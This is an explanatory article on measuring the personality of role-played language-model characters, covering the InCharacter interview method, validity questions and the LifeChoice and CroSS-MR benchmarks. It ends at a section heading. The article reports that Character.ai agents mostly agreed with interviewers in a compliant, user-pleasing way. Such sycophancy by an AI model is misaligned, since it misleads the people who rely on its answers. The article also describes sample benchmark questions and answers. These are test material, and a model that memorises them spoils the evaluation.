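# Personality tests on role-played language-model characters: what they measure and how prompt wording changes the answers

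## Characters, the models that play them, and personality scales

A role-playing agent is a language model set up, by prompt or by further training, to speak and act as a given character. The character may come from a novel, a film or a game, or may be a real person. Developers and researchers have borrowed tools from psychology to test how faithful the performance is. Some give the agent a personality questionnaire. Others interview the agent and have a second model score the answers, as in *INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), or set multiple-choice questions about the character's decisions and motives, as in the tests LifeChoice and CroSS-MR. It is hard to say what the resulting scores measure, because a language model can arrive at the character's answer in ways that have little to do with the character.

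*From Persona to Personalization*, a survey by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists several uses for role-playing agents, including emotional companions, video games, personal assistants, digital clones of individuals and social science research. It sorts the roles into three types. A demographic role represents a group, and a prompt as short as "You are a mathematician" can create one. A character role reproduces a known figure from fiction or public life. An individualised role is built from one person's data and changes as more data arrives. One agent can combine these types. For example, an agent that plays Socrates as a user's private philosophy tutor is an ancient Greek philosopher (demographic), a famous individual (character) and a tutor who adapts to one pupil (individualised).

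One of the commercial services is Character.ai, which PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes as a platform where users chat with AI versions of their favourite characters. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. On 2 December, it announced a buyer for the consumer platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and it expects the service to keep running. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

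### The character, the persona and the actor model

In an agent that plays Hermione Granger, the studious heroine of the Harry Potter novels, the target character is Hermione as the books present her and as readers know her. The persona is the description the developer gives the model, perhaps a few hundred words on her background, friends and manner of speaking, sometimes with excerpts of her dialogue. The actor model is the language model that plays her.

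These can easily differ. A developer may write a poor persona, such as one that covers Hermione's spells but leaves out her temper, and a model that follows it exactly will still not match the target character. A model may also follow a good persona only in part. Some developers also train the model on a character's dialogue or on whole books, so some of the information that would otherwise be written in the persona is stored in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it.

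The actor model also has default tendencies, the ways it answers or acts without a persona, which come from its original training on text and the later training that turned it into an assistant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *ANIMASK*, a study of model-played characters in simulated stories, that the persona "does not land on a neutral model" and that the defaults persist under every role. If a pirate character seems patient and even-tempered, those traits may come from the persona or from the model's defaults.

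### How a personality scale produces a score

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A personality scale measures such traits with many short statements, called items. John and Srivastava's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* (1999) has 44 items. Each completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent rates it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

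Item 30, "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", belongs to openness. An agent that strongly agrees gives a 5, which goes into the openness score unchanged. Item 41, "Has few artistic interests", belongs to the same trait, but a person high in openness should disagree with it, so the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6. A 1 becomes a 5, a 2 becomes a 4, and a 3 stays a 3.

The openness scale has ten items, eight direct and two reversed. Suppose an agent answers the direct items with 4, 5, 4, 4, 3, 5, 5 and 4, which add up to 34, and the reversed items with 2 and 1, which are scored as 4 and 5. The total is 43 and the average is 4.3, a high openness score. Without the reversal, the average would be 3.7. Some scales use the total instead of the average. The scoring instructions for the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), for example, call for summing the values. The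 total gives the same information as the average as long as the number of items is fixed.

Wang and colleagues define a scale as a set of items P, a list of dimensions D (the traits), a set of response options O and a scoring scheme f. The respondent's answers form a list A, and the trait scores are S = f(A). A language model can go wrong in producing A. Because f is arithmetic that works the same way for any list of numbers, S describes a personality only if the answers reflect one.

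Personality can be inferred from people's answers partly because they have lived with their traits for years and can recall how they behaved. A role-playing agent has only its persona, whatever it retained from training, and the wording of the item to draw on.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are when the test is repeated and what it measures has not changed. The simplest check with a language model is to run the questionnaire several times and see how much the scores vary. Another check compares answers within a single run. If ten items all measure openness, respondents who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers usually measure this internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha.

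Validity is whether a score means what the tester thinks it means. Random errors in answering lower reliability, but an error that recurs in the same direction every time does not, so the score stays consistent even though it is wrong.

An agent could answer 5, or "strongly agree", to all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, whichever character it is playing. Its openness score would be 4.2, the average of eight 5s and two reversed 5s, which count as 1s. It would score 3.5 for extraversion and neuroticism, and about 3.2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. These scores would be identical on every run, so the test would look perfectly reliable by the repeat-run check, even though it had measured only a habit of agreeing. All five scores are above the midpoint. Reversed items pull four of them back towards it, but openness has only two such items, so the agent would appear to play an imaginative,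 artistic character well.

Real agents show a milder version of this. Wang and colleagues found that questionnaire scores varied less between runs than scores from their best interview method, but agreed less often with human ratings of the characters.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts relevant behaviour outside the test. To establish it, a researcher gives the test, measures the behaviour independently and computes how strongly the two are correlated. If an agent's agreeableness score predicts how readily the character gives in during a quarrel, the score has criterion validity for quarrels, regardless of why it predicts the behaviour.

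Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the first full account of the idea. It dealt with properties, such as anxiety, for which no single outside measure is good enough to check a test against. In one example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but it does not establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over failed exams.

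More evidence is needed to tell whether the test measures anxiety or ambition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but is almost unrelated to social class, career aims or values. This pattern would be expected from a test of anxiety rather than ambition. A construct gets its meaning from all of these relations together, including cases where theory predicts no relation.

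By this standard, much of the evidence for personality tests on language models is thin. *MindShift* (2025) tested models with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, after prompts that described a psychological leaning. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the expected direction 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The items of each scale were also about as consistent with one another as they are for people, and the paper concludes that the questionnaire is a valid tool for language models. The shift in scores most directly shows that the models take in the description and answer in line with it. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which deals with artificial survey respondents, also requires a model to reproduce the internal pattern of answers across items and the known links between each trait and outside measures such as self-esteem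 and procrastination. A model can fail both requirements even when its trait scores move correctly.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It starts from the principle that a valid test requires an attribute that exists and causes the scores. The paper argues that researchers can reasonably assume people have something like conscientiousness, but cannot assume it of a statistical model. The objection is somewhat weaker for role-play, because researchers can test whether the actor model portrays a conscientious character without assuming that the model itself is conscientious. But the portrayal has to extend beyond the questionnaire. If the agent agrees that it does a thorough job and then plays Hermione as a student who hands in half-finished essays, the score describes only how the agent answers questionnaires.

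### Three explanations of a matching score

Suppose the agent that plays Hermione scores high on conscientiousness, and readers of the novels rate her high too. At least three explanations fit.

The actor model may be following the persona description, which mentions revision timetables and finished homework, and carrying those details over to items about thoroughness and planning. If so, rewriting the persona should change the score, and the same method should work for a newly invented character.

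The score may instead come from the model's training data, which will have included the novels or at least a lot of writing about them. Hermione's name alone might then produce the score, even with a thin persona. According to Chen and colleagues, models can imitate a persona in the prompt and, for widely known figures, can draw on knowledge in their parameters. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants to talk to Hermione, but it matters to a game studio writing a new character, because a high score on famous characters could depend on training data and would then be weak evidence that the model can play the new one.

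The model's default tendencies may also happen to match the character's. Developers train assistants to be careful and thorough, and such a model may agree that it does a thorough job whichever character it is assigned. Its match with Hermione is then a coincidence, and the same agent would play a slacker poorly. Such coincidences may be common. When Zhang and colleagues removed the persona at decision points in their simulated stories, the model's default action was still one the persona supported about three-quarters of the time.

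The explanations can be true at the same time, to different degrees for different traits, and the agent's answers alone do not show how much each one contributes. To find out, a tester has to change the persona, change how famous the character is, or compare answers with and without a persona. Rude, careless or reclusive characters make more informative tests than kind and diligent ones, because an assistant's default answers are less likely to match them by chance.

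### An invented example

A small calculation shows how a score can look right while the actor model does most of the work. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from fitting any model to data. Let c be the character's true score on some trait, from 1 to 5, where "true" for a fictional character can only mean what people who know the character well agree on. Let m be the actor model's default score on the same trait, and let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the character carries in the agent's answers. The agent's score y is then

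y = w·c + (1 − w)·m

With w = 1 the agent reproduces the character exactly, and with w = 0 it always gives its default answer. If w = 0.4 and m = 4, the default has more weight than the character and lies on the high side of the scale.

| True score of the character (c) | Agent's score (y) | Error | Same side of the midpoint 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | +1.8 | yes |
| 2 | 3.2 | +1.2 | no |
| 3 | 3.6 | +0.6 | character is at the midpoint |
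| 4 | 4.0 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 4.4 | −0.6 | yes |

Many tests reduce the result to high or low, depending on which side of the midpoint the score falls. By that rule the agent plays both extreme characters correctly, even though its versions are only 1.6 points apart and the original characters are 4 points apart. Somebody who talked to both versions would meet one person who is mildly low on the trait and another who is clearly high, rather than two opposites.

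The character with a true score of 2 ends up at 3.2, on the wrong side of 3. Every other character with a true score between 1.5 and 3 also ends up on the wrong side, while no character above 3 does. The errors are all towards the model's default, so overall accuracy depends on which characters are in the test. At w = 0, the agent ignores the character completely and scores 4 for everyone. If eight of ten characters in the test are truly high on the trait, that agent is right 80 per cent of the time.

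A correlation would not reveal the problem either. The agent's scores in the table rise in a straight line with the true ones, so the correlation is 1 even though the differences between characters have shrunk by more than half. The shrinkage does show up in the average size of the error, which is 0.84 points over the five characters. However, the character at 4 adds nothing to that error, because a character whose true score equals the default gets the right score at any value of w.

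Real agents do not necessarily blend character and default linearly, and the weight may well differ between traits. A tester can estimate m by giving the actor model the questionnaire without a persona. But w covers everything that pulls the answers towards the character, including both the persona text and the model's memory of the novels. The formula therefore can't separate these two influences, which matters for the rival explanations. To separate them, a tester needs characters that cannot have appeared in the model's training data, or famous ones with disguised names and histories.

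## Interviewing a character instead of giving it a questionnaire

A developer can give an agent playing Hermione the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and ask it to answer each with a number. Earlier studies of personality in language models mostly used this method. Wang and colleagues thought it was poorly suited to role-playing agents, so they built InCharacter to replace it.

One objection to giving a character a questionnaire is that the instructions conflict. The persona requires the model to talk like Hermione, while the questionnaire prompt requires it to reply "with the number only, without anything else". Some agents stay in character and refuse to take part. Another objection is that the number an agent picks may not match how it behaves in character. The model may misunderstand the scale's instructions or fall back on biases from its training data.

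Human patients pose a similar problem, because they may lack insight into their condition or deny it. Clinicians therefore sometimes interview the patient and fill in the scale themselves. InCharacter does the same with agents, using a second language model as the clinician.

### From a questionnaire item to a trait score

A language model first rewrites each item as a question ("Is talkative" becomes "Are you talkative?"), and a person checks the result. The tester asks the agent each question in a fresh conversation, so one answer cannot influence the next, and the agent replies in its own words. The interviewer model then scores the replies in one of three ways.

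In option conversion, the interviewer model reads a single answer and picks the best-fitting number from 1 to 5. The numbers are then scored in the scale's usual way. Dimension-specific option conversion also handles one answer at a time, but labels the options by trait, so that a 4 means "extroverted" rather than "agree". In expert rating, the interviewer model reads several answers about one trait and a description of the trait, then gives a single score. This lets it give a revealing answer more weight than an evasive one. The version that did best on the Big Five shows the interviewer model three or four answers at a time and averages the scores.

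The paper's worked example is Zhongli, a mysterious and elegant man from the land of Liyue in the video game *Genshin Impact*. Under self-report, the agent answers the item "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" with 1, "strongly disagree", and its openness score over all the items is a low 2.3. In the interview, the same agent replies that art is everywhere in Liyue and lets people experience deeper emotions and thoughts. Option conversion turns this reply into a 5. The interview's overall openness score is 3.7 with option conversion and 3.9 with expert rating, both high, as people who know Zhongli would expect.

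The agent must have come across differently on several other items too, because one answer cannot account for the whole difference. Openness has ten items, so changing one from 1 to 5 raises the average by only 0.4, from 2.3 to 2.7, which is still low.

The interview still relies on the agent's description of itself. The tester never sees whether Zhongli visits a gallery. If an agent describes a character one way and plays it another, an interview can miss the mismatch just as a questionnaire can. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) instead has other agents rate the subject on questionnaire items and combines their ratings into a final score.

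### How well the scores match human ratings

Wang and colleagues tested agents playing 32 well-known characters, including Hermione, Zhongli, James Bond, Shrek and Sheldon Cooper. They chose the characters partly for their varied personalities, so that an agent could not do well by always being kind and diligent. Each agent had a short description of its character and could look up the character's dialogue and experiences. This data came from two earlier projects, ChatHaruhi and RoleLLM. The agents used GPT-3.5 by default.

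Some of the descriptions contain very little detail. Hermione's prompt is 109 words long. It describes her as smart, diligent and confident, and instructs the model to know everything she knows, but it does not mention whether she worries or likes art. To answer items on those topics, the agent has to rely on her stored dialogue or on what the model already knows about a famous character.

The main metric is measured alignment, the agreement between an agent's test result and human ratings of the target character. A trait counts as right if the agent's score falls on the same side of the midpoint as the human label. A stricter version counts a character only if all of its traits are right. The researchers labelled each trait high or low using votes from the Personality Database, a website where fans classify characters. A trait is high if more than 60 per cent of the votes are for high, and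 low if fewer than 40 per cent are. They left out anything in between as ambiguous. Judging by the published results for each trait, 157 of the 160 possible Big Five labels remained.

The table gives the results with GPT-4 as the interviewer. They cover the Big Five and 16Personalities, a popular online test that sorts people into four-letter types.

| Method | Big Five: per trait | Big Five: all traits | 16Personalities: per trait | 16Personalities: all traits |
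|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 63.3% | 7.3% | 65.6% | 21.9% |
| Option conversion | 64.3% | 6.2% | 75.5% | 34.4% |
| Dimension-specific conversion | 72.2% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 45.8% |
| Expert rating, in batches | 76.6% | 31.2% | 80.7% | 44.8% |

Tossing a coin would get 50 per cent of the traits right, and all five Big Five traits right for about one character in 32. Self-report does somewhat better than chance, and expert rating does much better. The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of up to 80.7 per cent, but that figure is for 16Personalities. The best Big Five result is about four points lower.

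The all-traits figures are lower than the others mostly because every trait must be right at once. If every trait had the same chance of being right, independently of the rest, self-report would get all five right for 0.633^5, or 10.2 per cent of characters, and expert rating for 0.766^5, or 26.4 per cent. The actual figures are 7.3 and 31.2 per cent. In a cast of 32, that means about two characters instead of three for self-report, and ten instead of eight for expert rating. Differences this small do not show that errors cluster in particular characters. Some characters need only four right answers because ambiguous traits are left out, but with only three labels missing the effect is tiny. A developer who reads that a test found 77 per cent of traits correct should expect a fully correct profile for fewer than one character in three.

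Accuracy also varied widely between traits. With GPT-3.5 as the interviewer model, the agents matched the label on agreeableness for 30 of 32 characters, on openness for 24 of 32 and on conscientiousness for 23 of 31. They matched on extraversion for only 19 of 32 and on neuroticism for 17 of 30, little better than chance. Test scores for a character's extraversion or neuroticism are therefore much less trustworthy than the overall accuracy suggests.

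### Where the interview's advantage comes from

Most of the gain over self-report on the Big Five appears when the interviewer model scores the answers by trait. Option conversion uses the same interview answers as expert rating but beats self-report by only one point, so open questions alone do not explain the better results. On 16Personalities, option conversion gains about ten points over self-report, so the interview format seems to help there.

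Errors by the interviewer model probably explain much of the weak Big Five result, since even a one-point error can move a character across the midpoint. Wang and colleagues scored 100 cases by hand for each method and compared their scores with GPT-4's. In option conversion, GPT-4 chose the same number as the human in 57 cases, was one point off in 28 and further off in 15. In expert rating, it was less than a point off in 82 cases, exactly one point off in 14 and further off in only 4, mainly where the agent had contradicted itself.

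One of Hermione's published answers shows why it is hard to convert a single answer into a score. Asked whether she tends to find fault with others, the agent replies that she believes in pointing out people's mistakes, but that "It's not about finding fault". Taken literally, this is a denial, which raises her agreeableness score because the item is reverse-scored. But a reader who has agreeableness in mind will notice that pointing out people's mistakes is a way of finding fault with them.

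Newer models are also less accurate on fine distinctions. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a reply fitted a personality description. In the easy version, the wrong description was the opposite of the right one, such as low instead of high agreeableness. In the hard version, it involved a different trait, such as extraversion instead of agreeableness. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0 per cent on the easy version and 44.6 per cent on the hard one under a strict measure that compares whole groups of cases. Its score on individual pairs fell less, from 98.5 to 78.9 per cent. Some of the hard cases may be unfair, since a reply written to sound extraverted can also be agreeable. InCharacter's high-or-low labels are closer to the easy version, so a current interviewer model would probably do well on them, but it could still fail to tell two broadly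 similar characters apart.

Wang and colleagues' own explanation for the interview's advantage is that training data can easily bias the numbers a model picks in self-report, which would make different characters look more alike. As evidence, they report that the standard deviation of scores across the 32 agents, averaged over the Big Five traits, was 0.71 under self-report and 1.03 under expert rating. Asking the agent to reason before picking a number did not widen the self-report spread. In the earlier formula, a lower weight w on the character would shrink the differences between characters in the same way.

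The spread has other possible causes, though. When an agent refused to answer a questionnaire item, the researchers recorded the answer as "Neutral", and they do not say how often this happened. Suppose a rude character would have scored 1 on every item for some trait but refuses a third of them. Its average becomes about 1.7, so it looks more moderate even though refusing was in character. Expert rating may also widen the spread, because the interviewer model can assign a 1.5 or a 4.5 directly, while an average of ten mixed answers is rarely that far from the middle.

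A wider spread helps only if the scores also move closer to the human ratings, and on average they did. The mean distance fell from 23.2 to 18.2 per cent of the scale, or from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. So self-report probably understated real differences between the agents, but the figures do not show how much of this came from the actor model and how much from the scoring.

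GPT-4, the interviewer model, could also have recognised the characters and scored them from memory. Wang and colleagues hid the characters' names from it, but an answer that mentions Liyue, or one that begins "Well, Harry", gives a strong hint about who is speaking.

One of their additional experiments makes it unlikely that the interviewer model scored the characters mainly from memory. They interviewed the same agents with questions from other personality scales, about topics such as close relationships, hobbies and empathy, and had GPT-4 rate the Big Five from those answers. Accuracy fell from 76.6 to 65.0 per cent. These answers should contain about as many clues to a character's identity as the original ones, so a model scoring from memory should have done nearly as well.

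In the same experiment, GPT-4 rated only 59.9 per cent of the traits correctly when the agents responded to general instructions, such as a request for a ten-word disclaimer. Much of the measured personality thus shows up only when somebody asks about it. Models also have difficulty inferring real people's personalities from conversation. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested whether models could predict people's questionnaire answers from what they said, and the correlations were often close to zero. For "has few artistic interests", the reversed counterpart of Zhongli's item, the correlation was negative for every model.

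### The agreeable agents of Character.ai

An agent can still agree with everything when it is interviewed. Wang and colleagues interviewed Character.ai's versions of the same 32 characters, using GPT-3.5 as the interviewer model, and only 52.2 per cent of the Big Five traits matched the labels. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and given only a character description reached 71.3 per cent.

One reason may be that the Character.ai agents tended to agree with the interviewer. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 convert all 1,408 of these agents' Big Five answers into options, and 65.8 per cent came out as agreement and 17.1 per cent as disagreement. They describe the agents as compliant and pleasing to users. For example, when the interviewer asked Zhongli whether he was prone to worrying that things would get worse, the Character.ai agent said that he often thought about worst-case scenarios. The ChatHaruhi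 version replied that worrying solves nothing and that it is better to think calmly and look for solutions, which suits the character much better.

Most of the interview questions can be answered with a simple yes, so an agent that tends to agree can do so in a paragraph as easily as it can choose a 5 on a questionnaire. The low score does show that constant agreement is a poor strategy in this test, because some items are reversed and the characters vary. Character.ai keeps its models and character descriptions private, so the test cannot show whether the actor model or poor personas caused the low score. The results date from 2024 at the latest and are weak evidence about the service today.

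A low measured alignment can come from a bad performance, a bad test or a bad answer key. The transcripts suggest that Character.ai's low alignment comes from its performance. The answer key considerably affects the comparison between self-report and interviews.

### How reliable is the answer key?

A fictional character cannot take a personality test, so the researchers need people to judge what the right result would be. The Personality Database has the advantage of many voters, and Wang and colleagues used only characters with at least ten votes on each of the two main tests. But voters choose only which side of a trait a character falls on, so their votes are a poor measure of how strong the trait is. A character whom 95 per cent of voters call extraverted may be only mildly extraverted.

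For this reason, and to cover the other 12 scales, the researchers also recruited students who knew the characters. Two or three of them rated each character on 73 traits. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 60.9 per cent. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 100 per cent means perfect agreement. The version used here also penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

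The annotators agreed most on the Big Five and 16Personalities, at 75.9 and 77.0 per cent, partly because the researchers had discussed these scales with them. Agreement was much lower on some other scales, including one about attachment in romantic relationships, at 47.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original works rarely show this side of the characters. The agents matched only 47.8 per cent of the annotators' labels for attachment anxiety, but with so little evidence about the characters, it is hard to call the mismatches mistakes. The paper's average accuracy of 78.9 per cent over all 14 scales includes several scales with similarly weak labels.

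The choice of answer key also changes the main result. With GPT-4 as the interviewer model, expert rating matched the fan votes on 76.7 per cent of Big Five traits, but matched the invited annotators on only 67.5 per cent. Self-report fell less, from 63.3 to 60.1 per cent, so expert rating's lead over self-report shrank from 13.4 points to 7.4. With only about 157 labels, each of these accuracies has a standard error of three or four points, which makes the smaller lead much less secure. On 16Personalities, the lead hardly changed, going from 15.1 points to 14.4.

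The drop on the Big Five is more striking because the two keys were not independent. The researchers compared each annotator's judgments with the fan votes before accepting the judgments. They required annotators with one or two differences to explain them, and replaced any who had more. This screening should have brought the annotators' labels closer to the votes, yet accuracy still fell by nine points.

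Wang and colleagues trust the votes more for high-or-low labels because so many people vote. This is reasonable, and a later experiment slightly supports it. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) compares agents that receive a Big Five profile from self-report, from an interview or from the Personality Database. The Personality Database profile gave the highest score for consistency in conversation with each of three actor models, but the gain over having no profile was only 0.05 to 0.08 points. The interview profiles brought no clear gain. Fan votes may also appear in the training data of both the actor model and the interviewer model, in which case agreement with the votes could partly reflect what both models learned about fans' opinions in training.

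### Characters who change

Even a perfect vote would give each character one fixed label, but many characters change. Wang and colleagues mention James Bond, whose films span decades but whose annotations describe him at a single point. The personas make this worse by including such changes. Bond grows from a womaniser into someone more complex and introspective, and Thor starts out arrogant and learns humility. An agent could follow its persona by playing either the early or the late Thor, but on some traits only one of them can match the answer key.

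*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's responses reflect how a character changes over a novel. It uses language models to trace how the character's values, motives or relationships develop and to divide each development into phases. It then puts the same situation to the agent at different phases and compares each response with what the character should do and think at that point. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry's outlook moves from punishing wrongdoers in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth, so he should refuse at an early phase, hesitate in the middle and accept at a late one. An agent that plays a single fixed version of Harry will get at least some of these wrong.

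Song and colleagues tested six models on 25 main characters from five books. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 out of 100 when given only the character's name and the current chapter. It scored 57.7 with the best alternative context, such as summaries or passages from the book, and 62.4 with a description of the character's development up to that chapter. The description's advantage over the other contexts was only half a point for scenes taken from the book, where the passage already shows what the character does, but 7.7 points for situations outside the story's world. All six models did best with the description of the character's development. When three models received another character's development instead, the benefit largely disappeared, so the format alone could not explain the improvement.

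The test itself may produce part of the advantage, because the same pipeline of language models wrote both the character descriptions and the reference answers. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their account of a character is not the only defensible one. However, human readers accepted 205 of the 223 proposed lines of development and found 87.1 per cent of a sample of the judge model's verdicts plausible.

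The finding is a problem for the fixed labels InCharacter scores agents against, but it affects some labels more than others. Harry can become more forgiving without becoming more talkative, so a fixed label for extraversion may work well for all seven books. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between a character's stable identity and psychological states that change with its history. InCharacter's labels cannot show whether an agent is portraying Harry accurately but at the wrong age, so for agreeableness or neuroticism a tester would do better to choose a point in the story, write the persona for that point and ask the raters to judge the character as it is then.

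### What happens with other models

In the original study, using a stronger model to play the characters made little difference. When GPT-3.5 did the scoring, agents built on GPT-4 matched 73.9 per cent of the Big Five labels, compared with 72.0 per cent for agents built on GPT-3.5.

*CoSER* (2025) trained two role-playing models on dialogue from novels and ran InCharacter's Big Five test on them and seven other models. It also had people score seven models from 1 to 10 on how well they acted out scenes from books. Six models appear in both comparisons.

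| Actor model | Traits right | All traits right | Human score for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 32.6% | 4.97 |
| CoSER-70B | 75.8% | 34.4% | 6.78 |
| CoSER-8B | 75.8% | 21.9% | 4.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 21.9% | 6.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 21.9% | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 15.6% | 3.60 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 differ by only 1.4 points on the personality test, or about two labels out of 157, but human judges gave Claude almost twice the score. GPT-4o came first on traits but well behind Claude in the acting scores. The human comparison was small, with 60 scenes and one judge per scene. It also covered language, knowledge and the course of the conversation as well as personality, so its results need not match the trait scores. Still, a developer who chose between these models on the InCharacter score alone could easily pick one that people find much less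 convincing.

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) reports another rerun, which found little difference between models. On the English Big Five part of InCharacter, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.50 and seven Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, did as well as GPT-4 Turbo, and the largest, with 72 billion, did slightly worse. Yet on CroSS, a test about characters' motivations, the Qwen models improved from 26.3 to 62.9 per cent as they grew. The larger models were evidently better at some aspects of understanding characters, but this version of the personality test did not detect that. The scores are also far from those in *CoSER*, which suggests that results depend heavily on how researchers set up and score the interview.

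Other groups have adapted the approach. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) uses 120 Big Five questions and 60 on four-letter types to see how agents respond when their source material gives no explicit answer. *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) keeps the all-traits measure but applies it to 26 characters, with two small actor models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. Because these studies use different characters or questions, their percentages are not directly comparable to InCharacter's 76.6%.

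## Predicting a character's decisions and motives: LifeChoice and CroSS-MR

Unlike these variants of InCharacter, which all produce trait scores, LifeChoice and CroSS-MR consist of multiple-choice questions about single moments in novels. In LifeChoice, the model plays a character at a turning point and picks what the character will do. In CroSS-MR, the model is told what the character did and picks the reason. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 per cent right.

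A character's decisions are easier to verify than traits because the book records them. Victor Hugo wrote that Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, gives himself up, so nobody needs to vote on the right answer. A question about one moment also avoids the problem of characters who change. Motives are harder to verify because a novel may never state why a character acted, in which case the answer key depends on a reader's interpretation.

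### How a novel becomes a LifeChoice question

In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the first version of LifeChoice, which contains 1,462 decisions from 388 novels, one decision per character. They used SuperSummary, a website where literary experts publish chapter summaries, character descriptions and analyses. They kept only fiction told in chronological order and left out very popular books, which models might have memorized.

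GPT-4 used the experts' material to choose a decision that revealed something about the character, and stated the motive. It found the place in the novel where the decision occurs, so that the researchers could cut the text just before it. Its instructions required the reason for the decision to appear earlier in the book. GPT-4 also wrote the question and three wrong options. Students scored each question on four criteria, including how believable the wrong options were, and the researchers kept questions that averaged more than 6 points out of 8.

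In the paper's example, Valjean is a former convict who has become a respected mayor under a new identity. A court is about to condemn an innocent man who looks like him. Valjean can keep silent, persuade the man to run away, go to court and reveal the truth, or look for a legal loophole that saves them both. The right answer is to go to court, and the stated motive is his sense of morality and justice. In the question, Valjean has already adopted the girl Cosette, but in the novel he fetches her only after the trial. The checks did not catch this mistake.

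A model can get this question right without understanding Valjean, because an assistant trained to be honest and considerate might well choose to save the innocent man whoever it was playing. The question about Michael Corleone, the youngest son in *The Godfather*, is more informative. The right answer after the attack on his father is to kill the enemy and the policeman who protects him. The wrong options are to run away, hide, or ask the government for help, and an assistant's default tendencies would more likely lead it to one of those.

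The wrong options therefore matter a lot, and the paper describes them in two ways. According to the main text, they should be plausible for "an arbitrary person". In the instructions to GPT-4, however, they are options that the character might reasonably choose but that "are not the optimal choice". If GPT-4 followed these instructions closely, the right answer will often be the most sensible one, and a model could find it by choosing the option that would be good advice.

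### What the model and human readers need to know

The text before a decision is usually longer than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Xu and colleagues therefore gave the actor model a condensed profile containing a description of the character, passages from the novel, or both. They told it to play the character and return the letter of the option the character should choose. The table shows how GPT-4 did with different profiles.

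| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy | Accuracy with the motive added |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found by keyword | 26.08% | 75.88% |
| Passages found by similar meaning | 35.66% | 78.24% |
| Description by a language model (better of two methods) | 47.02% | 86.47% |
| Description by experts | 55.17% | 90.23% |
| Experts' description and passages | 62.92% | 95.46% |
| Experts' description and passages, found with CharMap | 67.95% | 96.87% |

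CharMap is the researchers' own method of finding passages. The model first picks out the parts of the description that bear on the decision, then uses them to search the novel. For Jaime Lannister, a knight in *A Song of Ice and Fire* who must decide what to do about an invading army of the dead, the search brings up a passage about loyalty and promises that a search using only the question might have missed.

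The motive can give the answer away, so GPT-4's jump to 95.46 per cent may not show that it can work out a decision from a motive. Valjean's motive, for example, includes the statement that he "decides to turn himself in to save another innocent person", which is almost the wording of the right option. Adding the motive to the keyword passages, which were nearly useless alone, raised GPT-4's score to 75.88 per cent. The high scores do at least confirm that most questions have an answer that fits the stated motive.

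Three students answered questions about six novels they had never heard of. They got 92.01 per cent right after reading the full text up to the decision, but only 66.82 per cent from a profile made up of the experts' description and passages. GPT-4 scored about 63 per cent with the same kind of profile. The test covered only 18 to 30 characters, so the students' score with the profile has a standard error of roughly ten points, and their lead over GPT-4 is too small to show that they did better. The 25-point drop from full text to profile is less likely to be due to chance, and it suggests that most of what the students missed was not in the profile.

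In their revised paper, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) enlarged LifeChoice to 2,512 decisions from 470 novels and tested newer models. Given the experts' description and passages, seven models scored between 57.84 and 61.12 per cent. The researchers conclude that the quality of the profile matters more than the model's ability to reason. That seems right for these models, at least judging by the small differences between their scores.

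A poor profile can't fully explain the low scores, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.32 per cent with the full text, about the same as its 61.09 per cent with the condensed profile. People did far better with the full text. It contained the necessary details, but the model did not use them well, either because it read them poorly or because it did not connect them to the decision.

The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than real role-play, which doesn't supply four options to choose from. The revised paper includes a check in which the model wrote the character's next action itself, and a second model estimated how strongly this action implied the real one. The different profiles ranked in much the same order as on multiple choice, but the best score was 49.15 per cent, compared with 65.28 per cent. These results need some caution because all four scores for passages alone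 match the multiple-choice scores to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

### Do the model's default tendencies give the answer?

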